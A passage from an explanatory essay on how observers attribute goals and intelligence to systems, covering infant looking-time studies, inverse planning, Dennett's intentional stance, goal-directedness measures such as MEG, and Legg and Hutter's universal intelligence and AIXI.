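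Gergely and Csibra replied, in an earlier paper also called *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (1997), that the Premacks' alternative was an imprecise restatement of their own theory. The two sides had become quite close on beliefs but still differed on efficiency, where the control group's results favour Gergely and Csibra. The circle in the control group's film reached the same target by the same route every time, but the infants formed no expectation about its path. The efficiency principle predicts this result, while the Premacks wrote that no theory could yet predict which paths would lead an infant to see a goal.

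The little man walking backwards remains a problem, because adults ascribe intentions to people who move inefficiently, such as dancers, who do so on purpose. Schachner and Carey (2013) found that when people see an intentional action that is an inefficient means to any outside end, they take the movement itself to be the goal. This saves the efficiency principle, since a dancer whose goal is to pirouette achieves it efficiently by pirouetting. But it also makes the principle harder to refute, since someone could also explain the circle's jump over nothing by saying that its goal was to jump.

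### Running a planner backwards

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used a computer model to make the principle of efficiency quantitative. A planning program takes a map and a goal and works out which moves to make. Their model does the reverse, working out the goal from a map and a series of moves. In their experiments, a small circle moved across a grid with walls and up to three marked goals. Each move carried a penalty of 1, or √2 if it was diagonal, until the circle reached its goal.

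The model assumes that an agent usually, but not always, chooses the cheapest option. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of −*β* times its expected cost, where a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | moves, map) ∝ P(moves | goal, map) × P(goal | map)

In a simplified case, the circle makes a single choice between two routes to its goal, round a wall or through a gap in it. Going round takes 10 units of effort if the goal is A and 12 if it is B. Going through the gap takes 11 for A and 10 for B. With *β* = 1, a circle heading for A goes round with probability *e*⁻¹⁰ ÷ (*e*⁻¹⁰ + *e*⁻¹¹) = 0.73, and a circle heading for B does so with probability *e*⁻¹² ÷ (*e*⁻¹² + *e*⁻¹⁰) = 0.12. If the goals seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing the circle go round raises the probability that it is heading for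 A from 0.5 to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. If the wall has no gap, the circle must go round whichever goal it has, so the probability stays at 0.5.

Baker and colleagues' participants reasoned in much the same way. When the wall was solid, they rated A and B about equally likely to be the circle's goal while it was going round the wall. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much less likely, because a circle heading for B would have taken the short cut through it.

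The researchers tested three versions of the model and a simple rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the circle has just moved towards. In the first experiment, 16 people judged the circle's goal partway along its path. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each one's answers and the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect match.

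| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in retrospect | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version matches people very closely in each experiment, but which version is best varies. The simple rule does nearly as well in the first two experiments. It fails mainly when the latest moves are ambiguous. When the circle had gone round a wall with a gap and was then moving in a direction that suited goals A and B equally, people thought A nearly twice as likely as B because they took the earlier part of the path into account. The simple rule gave the two goals about equal probability.

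Baker and colleagues told participants beforehand that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species. Their results are good evidence about how people infer which goal something has once they assume it has one, but not about how people decide whether it has one. The 2009 model also assumes that the agent knows the whole map, so it needs no separate account of beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a successor that infers what the agent can see and what it believes, as well as what it wants.

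### How much can looking times show?

An infant may look at something for longer because it is unexpected, but also because it is new, lasts longer or is more interesting. The 1995 control rules out the simplest of these explanations. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), which adapts infant experiments to test AI systems, also controls for duration by including a comparison in which the efficient and inefficient paths take the same time. It cites a 2017 study by Liu and Spelke which, like the 1995 control, found that infants form no expectation about an agent that has moved inefficiently from the start.

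Looking longer *after* an event does not prove that an infant had predicted something else. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, a shape moved behind a disc and came out near one of two objects. The researchers recorded where infants looked before the shape reappeared and how long they looked afterwards, and the two measures gave different results. Some of what psychologists call expectation may therefore be a judgement that infants make only after they have seen the outcome.

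Imitation provides evidence that does not depend on looking times. Csibra describes an experiment in which fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most of the infants later used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. The infants who saw her holding the blanket seem to have understood that she used her head because her hands were busy, and that they had no such reason to use theirs.

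### Seeing purposes where there are none

Adults, like infants, readily attribute goals to moving shapes. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and viewers described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Baker and colleagues cite later work in which adults had such impressions even after experimenters told them not to interpret the shapes in terms of minds.

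If the infants in the 1995 experiment thought the circle had a goal, they were also mistaken. The circle could not detect the barrier. It jumped because someone had animated a jump, and it went straight in the test only when the experimenters played the other film. A homing torpedo changes course when its target moves, but a film of a torpedo does not, and an infant might treat both the same way. The experiments therefore show that humans can attribute goals without regard to substrate, not that they are right to do so. The results are not evidence against substrate independence either, because the circle lacked any way of responding to the barrier, and something other than a living body could have provided one.

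This habit is useful even if it often misleads people. Csibra and Gergely, in *'Obsessed with goals'*, argue that seeing actions as goal-directed helps us to predict what others are about to do and to learn from them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss another explanation, which the psychologist Justin Barrett proposed in work on the origins of religion. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is much less harmful than mistaking a predator for a bush. If running away does 1 unit of harm and staying near a predator does 1,000, it is better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. An animal that runs when the chance is one in 500 is therefore acting sensibly, even though there is no predator 499 times out of 500.

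## A triangle moving on a grid: agent or device?

Baker and colleagues' model can infer a moving shape's goal only if we assume that the shape has one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) tested that assumption in *Agents and Devices*. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and calculated from its path how likely it was to be an agent heading for a balloon rather than a device reacting to whatever was in front of it. The calculation is a formal version of Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it.

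### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances that a chess player can take towards a computer opponent. Under the *physical stance*, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the energy through every circuit until the computer prints its move. This would work in principle but involves far too many variables. Under the *design stance*, the player assumes that each part does its job. A player who knows the program can then predict any move by following its instructions, provided nothing breaks. But by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Under the *intentional stance*, the player ascribes to the computer the goal of winning and some information about the game, then works out its best move.

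Ascribing beliefs as well as goals to a chess computer matters because its best move may depend on whether it has information about its opponent's weaknesses. Predictions from this stance can fail even when nothing is broken, because the program may play badly.

Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical, so an opponent, a programmer and a repairer may each take a different one toward the same chess computer. He wrote that people treat chess computers as rational "independently of any considerations about what substance they are composed of", and regardless of whether they are conscious. This stance, like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, therefore does not depend on substrate.

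Orseau and colleagues compare how simply three of Dennett's examples can be described in terms of mechanisms and in terms of goals. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the game-playing computer, they use AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This is true even of the part of AlphaGo that chooses a move from the current position without looking ahead, so a purely reactive system can still be easiest to describe by its goal.

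Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds what he calls a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. A physiologist would probably find no common feature that distinguishes these activities from the rest of the animal's behaviour. The goal of finding food therefore groups facts that a mechanical description leaves separate. A thermostat closes one switch in response to one reading, so it has no such variety for a goal to unify.

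### Are the goals real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs and desires are real enough if ascribing them lets us predict behaviour efficiently. He began with pictures of 900 black and white dots, which take 900 bits to send dot by dot. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, the sender can instead describe that pattern and list any exceptions, which is much shorter. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

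Dennett then applied this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. People have proved that a pattern in this grid can work as a general-purpose computer, so a large enough pattern could play chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to find the next chess move. Someone who recognised the pattern as a chess player could often work out the likely move in their head.

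Philosophers disagree about whether this makes beliefs and goals real. Jerry Fodor thought they are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which scientists would stop talking about beliefs. Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett, who called his position "mild realism", thought the pattern is really there but need not correspond to separate items in the head, just as a centre of gravity is not a separate part of an object.

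Robert Nozick objected that a being able to calculate the whole physical course of events would not need the intentional stance. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett replied that such a being would miss something real. The chess example supports this reply, since no one reading a complete list of cell states would learn that a game was in progress.

Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids explaining exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical one. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, in which a short program must be able to translate the physical system into the pattern. If translating the Life cells into chess moves required an enormous list of special cases, the chess would be in the list rather than in the cells. This test fits Dennett's chess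 player well, but it does not settle whether a system has only one goal, since several translations might be short.

### Ten steps towards a balloon

Orseau and colleagues define a device by how it responds to its inputs. Before each move, the triangle's inputs are its own last move and the cell in front of it, which may be empty or contain a wall or a balloon of one of four colours. This makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations, and a device's rule gives a preferred move for each. With four possible moves, there are 4²⁴ such rules, more than 100 trillion. An agent instead has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. It makes a best move towards that balloon with probability 1 − *ε* and a worse move with probability *ε*, its error rate.

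The observer does not know which rule, goal or error rate is correct, so the calculation averages over all of them. Statisticians call such an average a mixture. Let *D* be the probability of the observed path if the triangle is a device, averaged over all devices, and let *G* be its probability if the triangle is an agent, averaged over all goals and error rates. If agent and device seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

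P(agent | path) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*)

Suppose a triangle already moving right takes ten more steps in that direction, straight towards the red balloon, with an empty cell ahead each time. All ten steps happen in the same situation. If the triangle is a device, the observer does not know which of the four moves it tends to make in that situation, so the first step has probability 1/4. After one step, the observer gives the same move a probability of 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth step. Multiplying these ten probabilities gives *D* = 3! × 10! ÷ 13! ≈ 0.0035.

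If the triangle is an agent heading for the red balloon, going right is always the best move. The observer only has to learn how often the triangle makes the best move, so the probabilities of its successive moves are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which multiply to 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so *G* is at least 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023. The other balloons can add only a little. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.023 ÷ (0.023 + 0.0035) = 0.87.

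If the observer had instead considered 1,000 equally likely goals, of which only one fitted the path, *G* would be about 1/1,000 × 1/11 ≈ 0.00009. The probability of "agent" would fall to about 0.025, even though the triangle moved the same way. An observer who considers a thousand goals has a good chance of finding one that fits by accident, so a good fit is weaker evidence of an agent.

More evidence can make up for this. The table extends the example to longer straight paths and omits the tiny contributions of goals that do not fit.

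| Steps in a straight line | P(agent) with 4 goals | P(agent) with 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 75 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.87 |

### Circles, walls and a change of goal

Orseau and colleagues applied their method to six paths.

| Path | P(agent) |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 1.00 |
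| Follows the walls | 0.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 1.00 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 0.08 |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach, and a device would have been unlikely to get there. The result for the triangle that changed course depends on the extra assumption that agents occasionally switch goals. Without that assumption, the path looks like a very poor attempt to reach either balloon, and the device explanation fits about a trillion times better.

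Neither explanation fits the random path well. Both give it a lower probability than it would have if all four moves were equally likely at every step. The method favours "device" because it allows only two kinds of explanation and the device explanation fits slightly better.

The wall-following triangle is harder to judge. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might want to say it is trying to avoid walls, but they think we are less inclined to say so once we know that a simple rule, to turn when there is a wall in front, produces the same path. However, all four goals in their calculation were balloons, so they could not have detected a goal of avoiding walls. A fairer comparison would include that goal, and the result might then be much closer, as it is for the thermostat.

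The result also depends on how we measure simplicity. In principle, an observer could consider every device that a computer program can describe and give shorter programs more weight. But one of these devices is a program that plans a route to the red balloon, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planning code. Orseau and colleagues also consider counting a program's running time. This penalises devices that plan, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for the time its planning takes. They suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal's description twice. That is a reasonable adjustment, but we can't justify it from the triangle's behaviour.

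### How goal-directed is a mouse?

Orseau and colleagues' method gives the probability that a system is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how well a particular goal predicts what a system does, compared with random guessing. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

To predict behaviour from a goal, we need to know how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a policy could achieve by a given utility function. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other way, so as not to assume anything further about the system. In a single decision, this policy has the same form as the one in Baker and colleagues' model, with expected utility in place of expected cost and no minus sign. If *β* = 0, the system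 chooses at random. For a system that follows policy *π* and has *n* actions to choose from at each decision, the measure is:

MEG(*π*) = max E[ Σ ( ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* is one of the as-random-as-possible policies, and the one that predicts the system best gives the maximum. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system does. The first logarithm is higher when *q* gives a higher probability to the action taken, and the second is the score for random guessing.

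In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid and detects cheese on its left or right. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to *β* = ln 2. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. MEG is highest, at 0.69, for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, and 0 for one that chooses at random.

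We can read these scores as evidence. Each move by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random, so ten moves multiply the odds by 1,024. Ten typical moves by the 80 per cent mouse multiply them by only about 7.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. When they made the agent's actions more random, its MEG score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, even though the agent still behaved optimally. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

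When the researchers had a computer search for the utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed high. The agent was going to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of only those squares predicted its path better than the goal the researchers had given it. The goal that best fits an agent's behaviour may therefore not be the one it was given.

MEG also differs from Orseau and colleagues' method by comparing a goal with pure chance rather than with a simple mechanical rule. A thermostat or a wall-following triangle could therefore get a high MEG score for a suitable goal even if a description of its mechanism would predict its behaviour just as well.

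### Missing cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measures using MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse. They first remove the cheese. Every path is then equally good for obtaining it, so a mouse that searches the whole grid gets the same score as one that wanders at random. This resembles Perry's example of a person looking for a pin that is not there. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so its behaviour cannot show whether it wanted to end up there.

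MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to be zero for any outcome that a system cannot affect, and they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals rather than a lack of goals. On that reading, zero is the right score in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that researchers could easily deal with such technical problems.

Deciding how narrowly to describe a goal is harder. The mouse might have wanted that piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or only the protein. An observer can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and if that condition was met every time anyone watched, the behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities, for example by offering the mouse protein without the rest of the cheese, but others will always remain.

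A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes this problem more precise. If the mouse can affect its hunger only by getting cheese, its MEG score for cheese must be at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. So the measure cannot show that relieving hunger was the real goal and cheese only the means. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage. An agent working towards something next week must also appear to be working towards something tomorrow, so an observer can detect long-term goals from their short-term effects.

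Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse, which can see the first. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead the second. To tell which, the second mouse has to reason about the first mouse's strategy, which may depend on what the first expects the second to do. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation in practice, although a quantity can exist even if it is very hard to calculate.

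Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its internal numbers, but these programs did no better than chance. The researchers think this is because many different arrangements of numbers can serve the same goal. Their result gives some reason to doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a system, but it is weak evidence about agents in general. Sorting data into two groups is not much like pursuing a goal in an environment, and other ways of examining the networks might have worked.

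### One behaviour, many goals

Other researchers assume that a system may have many equally permissible goals. They study what it means to treat something *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether it is one. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an agent interpretation is consistent with a machine's internal workings. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which an agent sees only part of the situation.) An observer matches each internal state of the machine to a set of beliefs. These beliefs must follow Bayes' rule as the machine receives new inputs, and its actions must be the best ones given its beliefs and goal.

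This test depends only on the machine, so a machine can pass even if it seems to believe in a world quite unlike the one around it. This makes the test easier to pass, and it also lets us describe an agent as rational but mistaken, such as Okasha's salmon swimming towards a stream that has dried up.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only outward behaviour. They treat an agent as trying to make a success event happen at least once, in an environment that it believes in but that need not exist. They prove that any deterministic behaviour (one with no element of chance) is the only best way to reach some goal in some such environment. The proof works because we can always say that the system believes it will lose every chance of success if it does anything else. A triangle running in circles would then count as a perfectly rational agent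 that believes any other move would end its chance of success.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. This would undermine Orseau and colleagues' method if every interpretation had the same weight. But a description of the circling triangle's supposed goal would have to specify every turn the triangle makes, so it would be no shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. An observer who prefers simple goals can therefore give that goal very little weight. McGregor and colleagues agree that such interpretations are rarely useful, and admit that their framework does not yet determine which interpretations are better.

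Simplicity does not solve the whole problem, however. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that behaviour results from two unknowns: what an agent wants, and how well it turns its wants into actions. They call these the *reward function* and the *planner*. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to suit it. Suppose again that the triangle goes straight to the red balloon. All of the following would explain its path:

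- It wants to reach the balloon and always makes the best move.
- It wants to avoid the balloon and always makes the worst move.
- It wants nothing and makes these moves whatever the reward.
- It wants to make each of these moves for its own sake.

Watching for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Choosing the shortest explanation does not help either. Any pair of reward function and planner contains enough information to work out the agent's policy, and a few more lines of code can turn that policy into an explanation in which the agent wants nothing, or wants each move for its own sake. These odd explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that an agent that wants something and plans well becomes one that hates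 it and plans badly, also makes the explanation only slightly longer.

They argue that for humans, the sensible explanation is probably longer than the odd ones. In one experiment they cite, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to separate the part of each offer that reflects a real preference from the part that is a mistake, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. The first part of their argument is a proof, given a reasonable programming language, but this last part is a conjecture, supported mainly by the variety of human biases and by disagreement about what counts as rational.

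The same ambiguity affects MEG. Multiplying a utility function by −1 leaves the score unchanged, because *β* can also be negative. A mouse that always reaches the cheese therefore scores 0.69 whether we suppose its goal is to reach cheese or to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. The mouse would then count as working against the goal of avoiding cheese, but we would still be assuming that it doesn't have that goal and pursue it extremely badly.

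### Relative to an observer, but not arbitrary

Goals depend partly on the observer, but not every goal will do, because the observer doesn't decide whether predictions based on it succeed. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what will come next in a series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and expects few. Both can get rich, and neither has to be wrong. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in events, but people have got rich from those patterns "only by selling the patterns to others", not by betting on them.

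The triangle's goals pass this test. An observer who starts with four possible goals and one who starts with 1,000 disagree after ten steps, but after 200 both think the triangle is probably an agent. They can also move the balloon. If the triangle turns to follow it, the rule "always go right" has failed, and the goal has predicted something new. A trivial goal that just lists the triangle's past moves makes no prediction about its next one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks goals are just projections. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of it, since they grant that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

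But successful prediction does not always identify a single goal. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of the same person could both predict well over many years yet disagree about some important decisions, with no further fact to determine which is right. On Donald Davidson's milder view, two interpretations are like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks interpretations can differ more than that, because they may lead to different predictions.

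Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives cause the opposite difficulty. They all predict the same behaviour, so a gambler has no reason to choose between them, but the choice matters to someone who wants to help the agent or measure how well it achieves its goals. A triangle that goes straight to the red balloon succeeds completely if it wants the balloon and fails completely if it wants to avoid it. If intelligence is defined as success at goals, the triangle is either very capable or hopeless at this task. Hardly anyone would take the second possibility seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what kinds of mistakes they make. These assumptions may well be correct for people and mice, whose needs we know something about. For an unfamiliar machine, we would need some other reason to rely on them, such as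 knowing what its designers built it to do.

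## AIXI: an ideal agent and a universal measure of intelligence

Nobody can be certain what a mouse or an unfamiliar machine wants, but the designer of a test can decide in advance what counts as success. Legg and Hutter did this when they turned their definition of intelligence into a formula, *universal intelligence*, which scores every possible agent by how much reward it would collect across all the environments a computer could simulate. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition specifies exactly what perfect success at goals would require.

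### Observations, actions and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards to set goals because an agent with a built-in goal could have only that one. They also couldn't assume that every agent would understand instructions, since even cats and dogs mostly don't. A trainer can similarly use the same treats to teach a dog many different tricks.

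Their example is the Two Coins Game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. The observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is $1 or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. But if each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up 64 per cent of the time and one head only 32 per cent. An agent that keeps count of the results will learn to guess two.

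### Building the formula

To score an agent in one environment, we need to decide how much early rewards matter compared with later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns, the quick agent has earned a total reward of about 90 and the explorer has earned 36. The explorer catches up after 640 turns and is ahead from then on.

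Researchers often deal with this by discounting later rewards. If a reward loses 5 per cent of its value for every turn of delay, a reward of 0.7 is worth only 0.42 when it is ten turns away, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a limit like this, because any limit would be too short for some tasks. Instead, they require that the total reward from any environment be at most 1. The Two Coins Game could meet this requirement by giving a reward of 1/2 for a correct first guess, 1/4 for a correct second guess, 1/8 for the third, and so on.

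The total reward that an agent *π* can expect in an environment *μ* is its *value*, V(*π*, *μ*). In this version of the game with fair coins, an agent has a value of 0.5 if it always guesses one and 0.25 if it always guesses two.

The formula combines the values from infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

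*Kolmogorov complexity*, K, measures how simple something is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes how it responds to an agent.

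Each environment then gets a weight of 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of producing that shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of an agent's values over all computable environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*)

A complex environment can be easy if, for example, it has an elaborate structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want agents to benefit, on average, from applying Occam's razor to what they observe.

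### A generalist and a chess player

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist learns simple patterns quickly but plays chess badly. A specialist plays perfect chess and does almost nothing else.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one action | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
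| Alternate two actions | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.6 + 0.00098 × 0.1 = 0.219. The specialist scores 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 0.1 + 0.00098 × 1.0 = 0.029. A program that describes chess would need far more than ten bits, so the specialist's skill would count for even less, which is why Deep Blue gets a very low score.

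Legg and Hutter checked that the measure ranks simple learning agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that remembers which action earned the most after each observation does better, but it can't learn to alternate between two actions because it doesn't take its own last action into account. An agent with a longer memory can learn to do this.

Even that agent may fail in an environment that resembles a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns about five times as much as resting for both turns. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest, while one that looks two turns ahead will climb. Each improvement lets the agent do well in more environments, which generally raises its score.

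### AIXI

AIXI starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment and that simpler environments are more likely. After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the environments that predicted them well. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across possible futures.

For example, suppose AIXI is playing the Two Coins Game and sees two heads ten times in a row. If the coins are fair, the probability of this is (1/4)¹⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If both coins have heads on each side, it is certain. AIXI will therefore now assign a higher probability to two-headed coins than to fair ones, unless the program that describes two-headed coins is at least 20 bits longer than the one that describes fair coins.

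Since AIXI weights environments by 2^(−K) and maximises expected reward, it has the highest universal intelligence by definition. But nobody can build it, because K is not computable. To find the shortest program for something, a computer would have to try shorter candidates, some of which would run forever. No general method can tell which, so the computer could never be sure when to stop waiting. Even if K were known, working out all the possible futures would be impractical.

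Universal intelligence is not computable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are defining intelligence, not designing a test. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, which nobody can fully check. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all.

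### An agent with nothing inside

In the formula, an agent is only a function that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and returns the next action or a probability for each possible action. Legg and Hutter write that this function could be an algorithm, a function no computer can calculate, or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. If a brain and a silicon chip responded identically to every possible history, they would be the same agent *π* and have the same score.

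*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligences to engines. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have very little in common inside, but all convert other forms of energy into mechanical energy. The page likewise defines an intelligence as anything that does the work of intelligence.

This makes the measure independent of substrate, but like the verbal definition, it does not settle which materials can support a high score. Someone who agrees with Jaeger that a computer program cannot have the right organisation could accept the formula and still predict that no program will ever score very highly.

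The measure also does not depend on how an agent's parts are organised, so a gigantic lookup table of precomputed answers would score as well as an elegant program that gave the same answers. Nor does it count the resources an agent uses, whereas search efficiency compares them with the resources blind search would need. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter reply that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

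### The choice of reference machine

The main technical objection to the measure is that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. Hutter, one of the measure's inventors, proved this with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

The choice of machine matters much less for Kolmogorov complexity. A program written for one machine will run on another if we add a translator, so changing machines changes every complexity by at most the length of a translator. Mathematicians call this an *invariance theorem*. But a change of only ten bits in complexity changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

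Suppose we choose a reference machine with a built-in command for chess, so that chess takes 2 bits to specify and "repeat one action" takes 10. The chess specialist's score rises from 0.029 to 0.253, while the generalist's falls from 0.219 to 0.045. The measure now ranks the specialist as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen machine can also make AIXI itself behave stupidly. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent deviates. They call this punishment "hell" and the resulting set of weights a *dogmatic prior*.

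Suppose AIXI gives this environment a probability of about 99 per cent. Even if doing something would earn the maximum reward of 1 in a normal environment, the expected reward for doing it is only about 0.01. If doing nothing earns more than that, AIXI will do nothing, and it will never learn that the threat is empty, because the normal and threatening environments look the same to an agent that does nothing. Similarly, AIXI could keep following a policy that predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, even though guessing at random would get half right.

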